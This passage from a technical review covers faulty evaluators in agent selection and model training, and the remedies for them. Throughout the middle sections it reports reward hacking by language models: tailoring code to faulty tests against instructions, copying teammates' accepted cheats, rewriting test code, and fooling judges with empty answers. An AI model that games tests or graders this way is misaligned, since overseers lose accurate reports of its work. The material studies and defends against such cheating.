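where C is a corruption function that can differ from one state s to another. In a state where the evaluator works properly, C leaves the reward unchanged. In a state where the learner has, for example, short-circuited its reward sensor, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The same function can describe a software bug, a deceived supervisor or a badly specified reward. One of the paper's examples is an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

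Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which they define as the true reward a learner loses compared with one that knows the environment. Their first theorem is that if any true rewards and any corruption function are possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

The proof pairs each possible world with its mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose the evaluator always gives agent A a 1 and agent B a 0. Either these scores are right, or the true values are the reverse. The system receives the same scores in both worlds, so it behaves identically in them. If it always picks A, it loses nothing when the scores are right and 1 per round when they are reversed. Choosing by coin toss loses 0.5 per round on average in either world, and no rule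 has a better worst case.

A learner therefore needs some assumption about the corruption, and a limit on the number of corrupt states is not enough. Everitt and colleagues made the problem much easier by assuming that the learner can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. Even then, they constructed cases with only two corrupt states among n suspect ones in which the average regret per round approaches 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 out of a possible 1 when there are ten suspect states. This holds for a learner that maximises the observed reward and for almost any Bayesian learner that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. They note that their assumptions about moving and staying are realistic mainly in bandits and toy problems. A selection system is a bandit, so the result can apply to it.

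The learner fails because it can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state reports a high reward for itself, no other observation contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied "decoupled" feedback, which lets the learner find out the reward of one state while it is in another, for example from a supervisor's careful evaluation or an expert's behaviour. If at most q states are corrupt, the learner can work out every true reward in finite expected time, provided that each state's reward is visible from either

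- at least one state that is known to be safe, or
- more than 2q states, so that a majority vote must be right.

With one corrupt state, three observers are enough, and with three corrupt states it takes seven. The average regret then falls to zero over time. (The paper also studies a selection rule that tolerates some corruption by choosing at random among high-scoring options.)

In a selection system, the counterpart of a safe state is an audit that no agent can write to or influence. The majority vote is harder to reproduce, because it works only if few observers are wrong at once. The nine language-model judges described earlier were all wrong on the same 29 of 1,000 items, so a vote among them would have been wrong on each of those items too.

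### Handing decisions to an adviser

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) studies a learner that, in each round, either acts itself or lets a trusted adviser act. Some states are corrupt, and in those neither the reward nor the adviser is reliable.

The learner keeps a list of possible environments with a probability for each. From time to time it draws one at random according to those probabilities and chooses actions as if that environment were the true one. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might have taken the same action in every environment still on the list. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser, whose choice helps it rule out environments.

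Kosoy proved that the learner's loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4). Here γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the learner. The bound therefore shrinks slowly, and making it ten times smaller takes a horizon 10,000 times longer. It requires that:

- the learner starts in an uncorrupted state, and from such states the adviser never takes an action that could lead to a corrupt one;
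- in uncorrupted states, the adviser never takes a catastrophic action, meaning one that lowers what the learner can achieve in the long run;
- in those states, the adviser takes some nearly optimal action with at least a fixed minimum probability;
- a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption always exists;
- the list of environments is finite and includes the true one, each environment has finitely many states, and the environments agree on the reward wherever they agree that it is uncorrupted.

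The result seems to apply even to environments with traps that the learner can't escape. The proof discards only states that the learner can't reach from the start, so traps can remain, and the condition on catastrophic actions is meant to handle them. A reader objected in a comment that the result seems to cover only environments in which the learner can get from any state to any other, but that looks like a misreading.

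Kosoy concedes a more serious weakness. The adviser must already be able to avoid every catastrophe, which real people cannot do. In a selection system, the adviser might be a manager who sometimes picks the agent. The manager would need to recognise any agent that could tamper with the evaluator and never pick it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reward hacking is earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading without doing the task. Models differ widely in how often they do it. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 frontier models on tasks that involve using software tools, in which the models exploited the grading scripts at rates from 0% to 22.3%.

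These rates describe agents working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agent sessions to study what happens when agents can see one another's graded work. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty and failed every correct program. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by tailoring its code to the tests.

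Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions stating that a program counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was left out of the team instructions, 4 of 68 team agents did.

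Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the team's shared record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These were live teams, so part of the difference could come from problems that tempted everyone. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats in the record, which rules that out:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
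|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Many agents still copied a cheat after it had been caught. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer that checked the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record labelled it as accepted.

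Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Cheating did carry over between problems within a single conversation. When the record for the second problem was empty, 70% of agents cheated on it if they had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, compared with 32% if the first record had also been empty.

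The rates are probably higher than on ordinary tasks, because an honest agent could not pass these. But none of the models' weights changed during these experiments. The behaviour of supposedly fixed agents in a selection system can therefore change if they share a memory or a code repository. A single false positive can trigger the change, and auditing each agent in isolation would not detect it.

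In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models with a weak evaluator until the models learned to make it report a pass for programs that did not solve the task. They then showed ten such submissions, all from other tasks, to 14 models without this training. When the examples came from one of the sources, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 84.9% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 17.4%. Seven of the 14 models, including GPT-5.5, used it less than 1% of the time.

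A low rate can mean that a model is either unwilling or unable to cheat. It can also depend on the set-up. When GPT-5.5's first program failed and it received the error messages, it then used the trick in 24.9% of those cases.

Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for cheating to grow when each agent learns from the passing submissions of the one before. If cheats are rare at first, and agents never cheat without having seen an example, the share of cheats is multiplied at each step by about

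R = k × h / u

where k is the number of examples an agent sees, h is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is its chance of passing when none is. With k = 5, h = 0.1 and u = 0.4, R is 1.25 and cheating spreads. If the tasks are easier and u is 0.8, R is about 0.63 and cheating dies out, because honest submissions crowd out the cheats. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.40 (with a 95% interval from 1.44 to 6.34) when the copied code contained comments justifying the trick, and below 1 when it did not.

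A verifier that checks submissions before they are passed on multiplies R by the ratio of its acceptance rate for cheats to its acceptance rate for other passing submissions. To stop growth at R = 3.40, it must accept cheats less than 29% as often as the others. A verifier that also rejects a lot of honest work may therefore fail to stop the spread. The formula assumes that rejected submissions are hidden, and Vaid's reviewer experiment suggests that hiding them is necessary.

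In one experiment, a language model assigned each task to one of four coding agents based on their past submissions and pass records. Several of the models tested as selectors chose an agent that had learned to cheat in training more often than an otherwise identical agent without that training. The selectors did not have to be cheaters themselves to prefer the cheating agent, because its inflated pass record was enough.

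### Cheating inherited from training data

Developers often train a new model on a stronger model's answers, keeping only those that pass the tests. This filter also keeps answers that pass by cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences with an arithmetic puzzle that a model could pass by finding the right expression or by tampering with the problem or its test. A separate check, not used in training, determined whether the expression was right.

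Two of eight models learned to cheat when trained by reinforcement learning alone, while the other six improved at the puzzle. Those six were then trained on 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were cheats, before another round of reinforcement learning. This time Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat, at rates that peaked at 80% to 90% during training. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

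Some of that resistance depended on the amount of training data. In another test with 2,000 training answers, Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% whether 5%, 10% or 20% of the answers were cheats. A larger share only made the cheating start sooner. Gupta and Joshi report that filtering the training answers by true correctness removes the inherited cheating. For a selection system, this means that training the next agent on an archive of accepted outputs is risky unless someone has audited the archive.

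### Cheating that returns after it fails

A model that stops cheating may start again. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems. The models were allowed to change the code that tested their answers, but nothing suggested that they do so. In the first 10 steps, both models often tried to change the tests but mostly failed to gain from it. They then mainly tried to solve the problems until about step 25, when they went back to changing the tests and succeeded. This pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds. By the end, Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%. When Phi-4-mini was given new problems without access to the test code, its success rate was 1.2%. It was 15.2% when the model had also been trained without that access.

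Whether the models returned to cheating depended on how much reward honest work earned. Phi-4-mini kept solving the easier problems and never went back to cheating on them, while the weaker Llama model did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count in each step, both models returned to cheating sooner. Wu and Tang misconfigured the permission deliberately, and they note that restricting access is the simpler fix in practice. Still, in a pilot that ended at step 20, the problem would have seemed to be gone.

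Correcting the reward may not remove an agent's learned tendency to cheat. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) took a model that was cheating about 40% of the time and trained it with the true reward. The model cheated less, but direct tests for the learned tendency found no measurable decline. When the faulty reward returned after 80 steps, cheating rebounded rapidly. Blocking two of three loopholes moved the cheating to the third. A developer who repairs the evaluator and retrains the agent therefore can't assume that the agent is safe to use with a different, weaker evaluator.

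Testing a model before training gives only a rough idea of when cheating will begin. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks, with 33 combinations of training settings. When cheating began depended on the model's initial tendency to cheat, the training settings, and chance. Cheating began earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem, and moving from easy problems to hard ones made cheating worse.

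## Correcting the reward and strengthening the evaluator

When an operator knows how often an evaluator errs, the easiest remedy is to keep the evaluator and adjust each score for the evaluator's average error. This suits random errors. Errors that depend on the agent, the task or a trick that fools the evaluator usually call for more work, such as adding a second evaluator or collecting trusted labels.

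### Adjusting each score

Let s be 1 if the evaluator accepts an output and 0 if it rejects it. The correction subtracts the false positive rate and divides by J:

corrected score = (s − FPR) / J

For a correct output, s averages 1 − FNR, so the corrected score averages (1 − FNR − FPR) / J = 1. For a wrong output, s averages FPR, so the corrected score averages 0. The correction is therefore unbiased, meaning it matches the truth on average, although any single score can be far off. For example, with a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%, J is 0.6, so an accepted output scores 0.7 / 0.6 ≈ 1.17 and a rejected one scores −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5.

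The two possible scores lie 1/J apart. If q is the acceptance rate, the variance is

variance of the corrected score = q × (1 − q) / J²

At an acceptance rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 0.5 with J = 1, but 5 with J = 0.1. At J = 0 the correction is undefined.

The correction adds no information, because dividing by J scales the gap between two agents and the noise by the same factor. Telling the agents apart therefore takes as many trials as before. If a selection system uses the same error rates for every agent, dividing by J has the same effect as raising the learning rate, and subtracting the false positive rate only shifts the baseline. For two agents, random errors with J = 0.5 already halve the safe learning rate. Correcting the scores halves it again, to a quarter of the safe rate with a perfect evaluator.

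### Why the rates have to belong to the agent

In the earlier example of a lenient evaluator, agent A is right 80% of the time and agent B 65%, but the evaluator accepts 66% of A's outputs and 76% of B's. The correction estimates an agent's accuracy as (acceptance rate − FPR) / J, and the result depends on which agent's outputs were used to measure the evaluator's error rates.

| Error rates used | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
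|---|---|---|
| A's rates for both agents | 80% | 94% |
| Pooled rates from equal numbers of outputs | 64% | 81% |
| Each agent's own rates | 80% | 65% |

The first row could arise if the operator measured the evaluator before B joined the pool. Correcting with any shared pair of rates that has a positive J keeps the agents in the order of their acceptance rates and widens the gap between them. With the pooled rates, the correction would cause the worse agent to take 95% of the work after about 730 rounds, instead of 1,270 without it.

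Correcting each agent's reward with the evaluator's error rates for that agent gives the right ranking, but measuring those rates requires labels. Suppose an audit of 143 of B's outputs finds 50 wrong ones, of which the evaluator accepted 20. The 95% interval for B's false positive rate is 28% to 54%, so B's corrected accuracy could be anywhere from 53% to 71%, even if the other figures are exact. The same labels give a direct estimate of B's accuracy, 65%, with a narrower interval of 57% to 72%, so the operator could simply compare the agents' audited accuracies. The correction becomes useful later, if an agent's accuracy changes while the evaluator's error rates for it stay the same.

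### From noisy games to language models

The formula came from work on learning from mislabelled data. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) adapted it to reinforcement learning and extended it to rewards with more than two levels. The paper's confusion matrix C lists how often each true reward appears as each observed one, and multiplying the list of rewards by the inverse of C gives the corrected rewards. With two levels, the determinant of C is J. Wang, Liu and Li proved that learning still converges on the best behaviour, and that the number of samples needed grows by at most a factor of order 1/J². On five Atari games, the correction raised the average score by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) later extended the model to continuous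 rewards.

Wang and colleagues also estimated the error rates without trusted labels, by scoring the same situation repeatedly and treating the aggregate as the truth. This works only when errors vary from one attempt to the next, because a test suite that accepts the same wrong program every time would seem to have no errors.

Cai and colleagues (2025) brought two versions of the correction to RLVR, and Gupta and Joshi summarise their results. The backward correction is the formula above. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, and simple arithmetic explains how that can be enough. Suppose an accepted output scores FNR and a rejected one scores −(1 − FNR). A correct output then averages

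(1 − FNR) × FNR − FNR × (1 − FNR) = 0

and a wrong one averages −J. The false positive rate affects only the size of the penalty for wrong outputs, so training still moves in the right direction, only more slowly.

This shortcut is risky when choosing between agents. An agent's average score is −J times its share of wrong outputs, so the agent whose outputs the evaluator judges least accurately gets the smallest penalty per wrong output. Agent A, wrong 20% of the time with J = 0.7, averages −0.14. An agent that is wrong 50% of the time with J = 0.2 averages −0.10 and ranks higher.

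In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. They estimated the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### How much the correction gains with real evaluators

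GRPO cancels the correction completely because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to avoid this. One is to use Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the spread. The other is to estimate what the spread would be with correct rewards, by subtracting the variance that the errors add, and divide by that.

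They measured the error rates of three reward models (models trained to score answers) on a calibration set in which they had deliberately corrupted half the correct answers. They then trained two small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K (school mathematics) and APPS (programming).

| Task | Reward model | J | Model trained | Accuracy without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
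| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

All six results improved, but the reason isn't entirely clear. Dr. GRPO already removes the false positive rate when it subtracts the group's average reward, so a correction with one shared pair of rates can only multiply the rewards by 1/J. This makes the rewards larger relative to the KL penalty, which limits training more when the rewards are noisy. A developer might get the same gain by weakening the penalty, without measuring any error rates.

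Another comparison in the paper suggests that chance plays a large part in the results. Ordinary GRPO cancels the correction when the spread isn't adjusted, so training should be the same as with no correction. Yet Qwen3-0.6B reached 72.8% with this version and 76.5% without any correction. Because the two methods are algebraically the same, the 3.7-point difference must come from chance or a detail of the software, although El Mansouri and colleagues take it as evidence that the adjusted spread is necessary. The difference is larger than four of the six gains in the table.

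More compute does not seem to substitute for a more accurate reward. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, adding false positives and false negatives to the reward and varying the number of attempts per problem. The accuracy gap from these errors persisted even with substantially more attempts.

### Wrong answers that the model already believes

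The correction fails when errors follow the model's own mistakes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) built an answer key from apparently wrong answers given by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after removing the 16.4% that were actually correct. With half of the key wrong, they tried five improved training algorithms, including the forward correction with the true error rates. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO with a correct key, and none clearly beat ordinary GRPO with the faulty key.

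A single pair of error rates cannot describe an evaluator whose error rates differ between problems. Suppose the answer key for one problem is wrong, and 40% of the model's wrong attempts match it. On that problem the evaluator rejects every correct answer and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.4. On a problem with a correct key, J is 1. Dividing every score by the average J scales up the misleading rewards by the same factor as the accurate ones.

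Zhu and Kang found the same with natural errors. They checked 600 training examples for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and 372 needed repair. One researcher proposed each fix and another checked it. Across five models, training on the repaired examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the originals. Models trained on the originals with the forward correction were still 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than those trained on the repaired examples.

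### A second check where the first evaluator errs

If an evaluator errs mostly by rejecting correct outputs, a second evaluator can review only the rejections. *TinyV* does this for mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model behind a rule-based checker. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct attempt on about half of the problems, while more careful labelling by two large models found none on 35%. The second check therefore lets GRPO learn from problems that would otherwise contribute nothing to training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the second check added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%.

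A second check on rejections can only add acceptances, including false ones. If the two evaluators err independently,

new FNR = FNR₁ × FNR₂

new FPR = FPR₁ + (1 − FPR₁) × FPR₂

The rule-based checker measured earlier on MATH-500 had no false positives, a false negative rate of 10.4% and a J of 0.90. The language-model verifier in the same comparison had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. If it reviewed the answers the checker rejected, the false negative rate would fall to 1.7%, but the false positive rate would rise to 33.6% and J would drop to 0.65. A second check with the same false negative rate would raise J only if its false positive rate were below about 9%. Gupta and Joshi note that *TinyV* does not report the false positive rate of its verifier.

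An evaluator that accepts too much needs a second check on the outputs it accepts. Suppose a reviewer checks every output from A and B that the lenient evaluator accepted, with a 20% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate for both agents. The overall acceptance rates become 61.2% for A and 61.5% for B. This requires a second review of about 70% of outputs and shrinks B's lead from almost 10 points to 0.3, but B, the worse agent, is still ahead. A reviewer that made no mistakes would put A ahead, at 64.0% against 61.8%.

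### Replacing or retraining the evaluator

A more accurate evaluator often helps less than one would expect from its accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a trained verifier that is far more accurate than a common rule-based checker but improved training by only 0.8 points. A rule-based checker backed by a model improved it by 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time. In another study, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a model worse, while judges right at least 92% of the time improved it. These thresholds are rough, because overall accuracy does not show which mistakes a model can learn to repeat.

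Switching from a rule-based verifier to a language model can replace harmless errors with dangerous ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model in training learned to fool a fine-tuned verifier that wrote out its judgment. From about step 450, the model's reward no longer tracked its accuracy. A verifier that only classified answers remained reliable.

Developers can also retrain a judge on the inputs that fooled it. Some judges accept answers that contain no solution, such as a lone colon or an opening phrase. Zhao and colleagues found that, on average, such answers fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6%. They reduced the rate to 0.1% by training a judge on answers cut off early and labelled as wrong. They tested this judge only on fixed answers, not as the reward for a model in training.

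Li, Wu and Liu did test a retrained judge during training, according to Gupta and Joshi. They searched for words that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. A new search found words that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Retraining evidently closes known loopholes but leaves others open, so the search has to be repeated for as long as the judge is in use.

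Loopholes in the software around the evaluator can be cheap to close. In one test of agents that use tools, hardening the grading scripts cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering task success. An automated repair loop fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. These fixes should come before retraining a judge, because a more accurate judge doesn't help if an agent can overwrite its verdict.

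### Panels of judges

A panel of judges helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. The nine language models in Kohli's test were only about as useful as two independent judges. If all the judges prefer fluent explanations, their vote will still favour agent B.

Attempts to combine the votes better have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi describe a method called CARE, which is meant to separate the quality of an answer from features that sway all judges alike. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and resisted two of the tricks that make judges accept empty answers. The more complex combinations that Kohli tried gained little. Nobody in the survey had used either as a training reward. An operator with money for nine verdicts would probably do better to combine different kinds of check, such as a test suite, a rule and one model.

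### A small number of trusted labels

Labels from outside the evaluator can correct errors that no adjustment of its scores would reveal. Moya and colleagues showed this with a method called projected audit correction. In each round, auditors label some of the answers that the verifier accepted. The method computes the change to the model that would make the wrong ones less likely, removes any part that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and adds the rest to the ordinary update. Acceptance keeps rising at the same pace, so probability shifts from wrong accepted answers to correct ones.

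They tested it by training Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. Without audits, training ended with 99.4% of answers accepted and 2.2% correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the correct share to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%.

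The result shows that trusted labels can stop a model from exploiting a loophole, but the task made this easy. Copying the hint was the obvious way to cheat, so a quarter of the accepted answers gave plenty of examples. A task with many different rare errors would need far more labels. The theorem behind the method also assumes that the audits cover every accepted error, and both the theorem and the experiment assume that auditors are always right.

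A selection system can use a simpler version. Suppose auditors check a random share ρ of all outputs, and c is 1 if the output is in fact correct and 0 if not. The system uses s as the reward for unaudited outputs and

s + (c − s) / ρ

for audited ones. The average is s + ρ × (c − s) / ρ = c, the truth, whatever kind of mistake the evaluator makes and whichever agent it favours. The auditors must choose outputs at random, and agents must not know which ones they will choose.

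The correction makes the reward noisier. If auditors check 10% of outputs, a wrong output that the evaluator accepted scores 1 − 1/0.1 = −9 when they catch it. By the usual formula, telling A from B takes about 1,240 outputs from each agent, 124 of them audited. Using trusted labels alone takes 135 per agent, so the evaluator's scores save only 11 labels per agent, in line with the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved. This method is mainly a safe way to feed audits into a running system, and it needs a low learning rate.

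A few correct labels can matter more when there is no answer key. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained on their own majority answers avoided collapse when researchers added correct labels for 20% of the problems, but only if they chose those problems deliberately rather than at random. In another study, a model's majority answer earned a reward only if a formal proof confirmed it, and the results were almost the same as with a full answer key (35.40 against 35.56). The exact checker that Egashira and colleagues used at intervals is a similar remedy.

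### Ignoring doubtful verdicts

A system can also skip the update when the score is unreliable. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* builds on the finding that a reward model is more reliable at some score levels than at others. Its method drops answers whose scores fall in the unreliable ranges, which improved training on programming and mathematics.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, add a statistical guarantee, which they call a certificate. If the system has high confidence in a verdict, it applies the update. If its confidence is moderate, it appeals to a second verifier, and applies the update only if the two agree and the second is confident enough. Otherwise it abstains. A separate set of labelled outputs then determines which confidence thresholds are acceptable. For a target of at most 8% harmful updates among those applied, a set of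 thresholds passes if

average of (h − 0.08 × b) + √(ln(3G/δ) / 2n) ≤ 0

Here b is 1 if the system applied the update, and h is 1 if it applied an update in the wrong direction. G is the number of threshold settings under consideration, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and n is the number of labelled outputs. The settings must also meet limits on coverage (the share of updates applied) and on the number of appeals. If no setting passes, the system always abstains.

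They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on GSM8K with three random seeds:

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Harmful share of applied updates | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply every update | 70.5% | 100% | 9.1% | 1.00 |
| Correct for known error rates | 72.4% | 99.9% | 8.3% | 1.08 |
| Second verifier on every output | 73.5% | 73.7% | 6.7% | 1.38 |
| Certificate without appeals | 73.2% | 31.9% | 7.5% | 1.04 |
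| Certificate with appeals | 74.1% | 41.3% | 7.0% | 1.16 |

The certified system had the highest accuracy but discarded almost 59% of its updates. Consulting a second verifier every time kept far more updates, and a slightly smaller share of them were harmful, but it used more resources. Abstaining is therefore attractive mainly when consulting a second verifier takes many resources and generating new outputs takes few.

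The guarantee also needs many labels. At the coverage and harm in the last row, the average in the formula is −0.0042, so the square root can be no larger than 0.0042. Making it that small takes about 113,000 labelled outputs, even with one threshold setting and 95% confidence. With 10,000, the observed share of harmful updates would have to be about 4.5% or less to certify a limit of 8%. Labels on that scale can come from an answer key but not from a bank's investigators.

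A certificate covers only the conditions in which it was made. When Hu and colleagues applied a certificate made on GSM8K to SVAMP, another set of school mathematics problems, the share of harmful updates rose to 10.7%, above the target. Recalibrating on the new problems brought it down to 7.4%. In a selection system, the mix of outputs changes whenever the favoured agent changes, so certificates would often become invalid. The guarantee also does not cover the final result of training, since it limits only the share of individual updates that point the wrong way.

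Skipping verdicts can also favor the worse agent when agents compete. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. Agent P is right on 90% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones, while agent Q is right on 95% and 45%. P is better overall, at 80% to Q's 70%. If the evaluator is unsure about the hard tasks and the system skips those verdicts, Q wins by 95% to 90%, even though every remaining verdict is correct. Operators should therefore track the share of skipped verdicts for each agent and type of task, and send some of the skipped outputs to auditors.

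### Choosing a remedy

Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of their 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. For each kind of error, the table lists the remedy with the strongest case.

| What the audit finds | Remedy to try first | Main cost | Where researchers tested it |
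|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors at the same rate for every agent | More trials at a lower learning rate; correct the scores if a penalty holds the system back | Rounds grow with 1/J² | Artificial errors and real reward models, in model training |
| Different error rates for different agents | Compare audited accuracies, or correct with each agent's own rates | Labels for every agent | Not tested in selection |
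| Many correct outputs rejected | Second check on rejections | 6% longer training steps in *TinyV* | Rule-based mathematics checkers |
| Many wrong outputs accepted, with no trick behind them | Second check on acceptances, or better tests | A second review of most outputs | Mostly on fixed outputs |
| Wrong answer key | Repair the key | Two people per example in Zhu and Kang's study | Mathematics and database queries |
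| A trick that candidates can repeat | Close the loophole, retrain the judge on it, and audit at random | Continuing search and labels | A few judges and tasks |
| Verdicts the evaluator is unsure about | Appeal, then abstain | 59% of updates in Hu and colleagues' test | School mathematics |
| An accurate evaluator with the wrong criterion | Rewrite the criterion | The owner's time | Not tested by Mahmoud and colleagues |

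An operator who combines remedies should repair the evaluator before correcting its scores. A second check that removes most false negatives also changes J, so a correction based on the old rates would adjust for mistakes the evaluator no longer makes.

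## Limiting how far the system can favour one agent

Besides improving the scores, an operator can limit how strongly the system acts on them by capping the share of work one agent can get, guaranteeing every agent a minimum share, or choosing at random between agents that seem equally good. These limits work even if nobody knows which agent the evaluator misjudges. But they restrict a leading agent equally whether or not it deserves its lead.

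### What a cap does to accuracy

Take the two agents from the lenient-evaluator example, A, which is right 80% of the time, and B, which is right 65% of the time. If the leading agent does as much of the work as the cap allows and the other does the rest, the system's true accuracy is:

| Cap on the leading agent | B leads (wrong agent) | A leads (right agent) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65.75% | 79.25% |
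| 80% | 68% | 77% |
| 60% | 71% | 74% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

Lowering the cap from 95% to 60% gains 5.25 points if the wrong agent leads and costs 5.25 points if the right one does. With c for the cap and w for the probability that the wrong agent leads, the expected accuracy is

0.65 + 0.15 × (w + c × (1 − 2w))

Expected accuracy rises with the cap c whenever w, the probability that the evaluator ranks the agents wrongly, is below one half. For example, if w is 20%, lowering the cap from 95% to 60% reduces expected accuracy from 76.6% to 73.4%. A tighter cap raises expected accuracy only if w is above one half, and an operator who believed that would do better to give most of the work to the agent the evaluator ranks lower.

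With more agents, a cap can lower accuracy even when the leader isn't the best agent. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time, another 75%, and five others 60%. If the second-best agent leads and the others share the remaining work equally, the same change in the cap lowers accuracy from 74.4% to 70.3%, because most of the work taken from the leader goes to less accurate agents.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove a general version of this result in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. If a decision-maker knows how the scores relate to true quality, some deterministic rule does at least as well on average as any lottery. A lottery's expected result is an average over its possible outcomes, so at least one of those outcomes is as good as the average. The proof covers only a single decision, so it leaves out anything the system could learn from choosing agents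 it would otherwise have passed over.

### What can justify a cap

A cap keeps the other agents working, which gives the operator a chance to notice that one of them is better. More scores from the same evaluator do not help the operator notice this, because they only make a biased ranking look more certain. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that if a judge's scores look the same whichever of two options is better, no method that uses only those scores can reliably find the better one. The other agents' outputs are useful only if auditors check some of them and the operator acts on the results.

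With audits, the trailing agent needs only a very small share of the work. Suppose a bank handles 7,000 payments a week, B leads, and a 2% floor gives A about 140 payments a week. Auditors check 135 outputs from each agent, and the bank then switches to whichever agent was right more often, which is the wrong choice about 0.3% of the time. Even if B leads for the whole first week, average accuracy over the year is about 79.4%. With a 60% cap and no audits, accuracy stays at 71% for as long as B leads. If A leads from the start, the floor lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and the 60% cap lowers it by 6.

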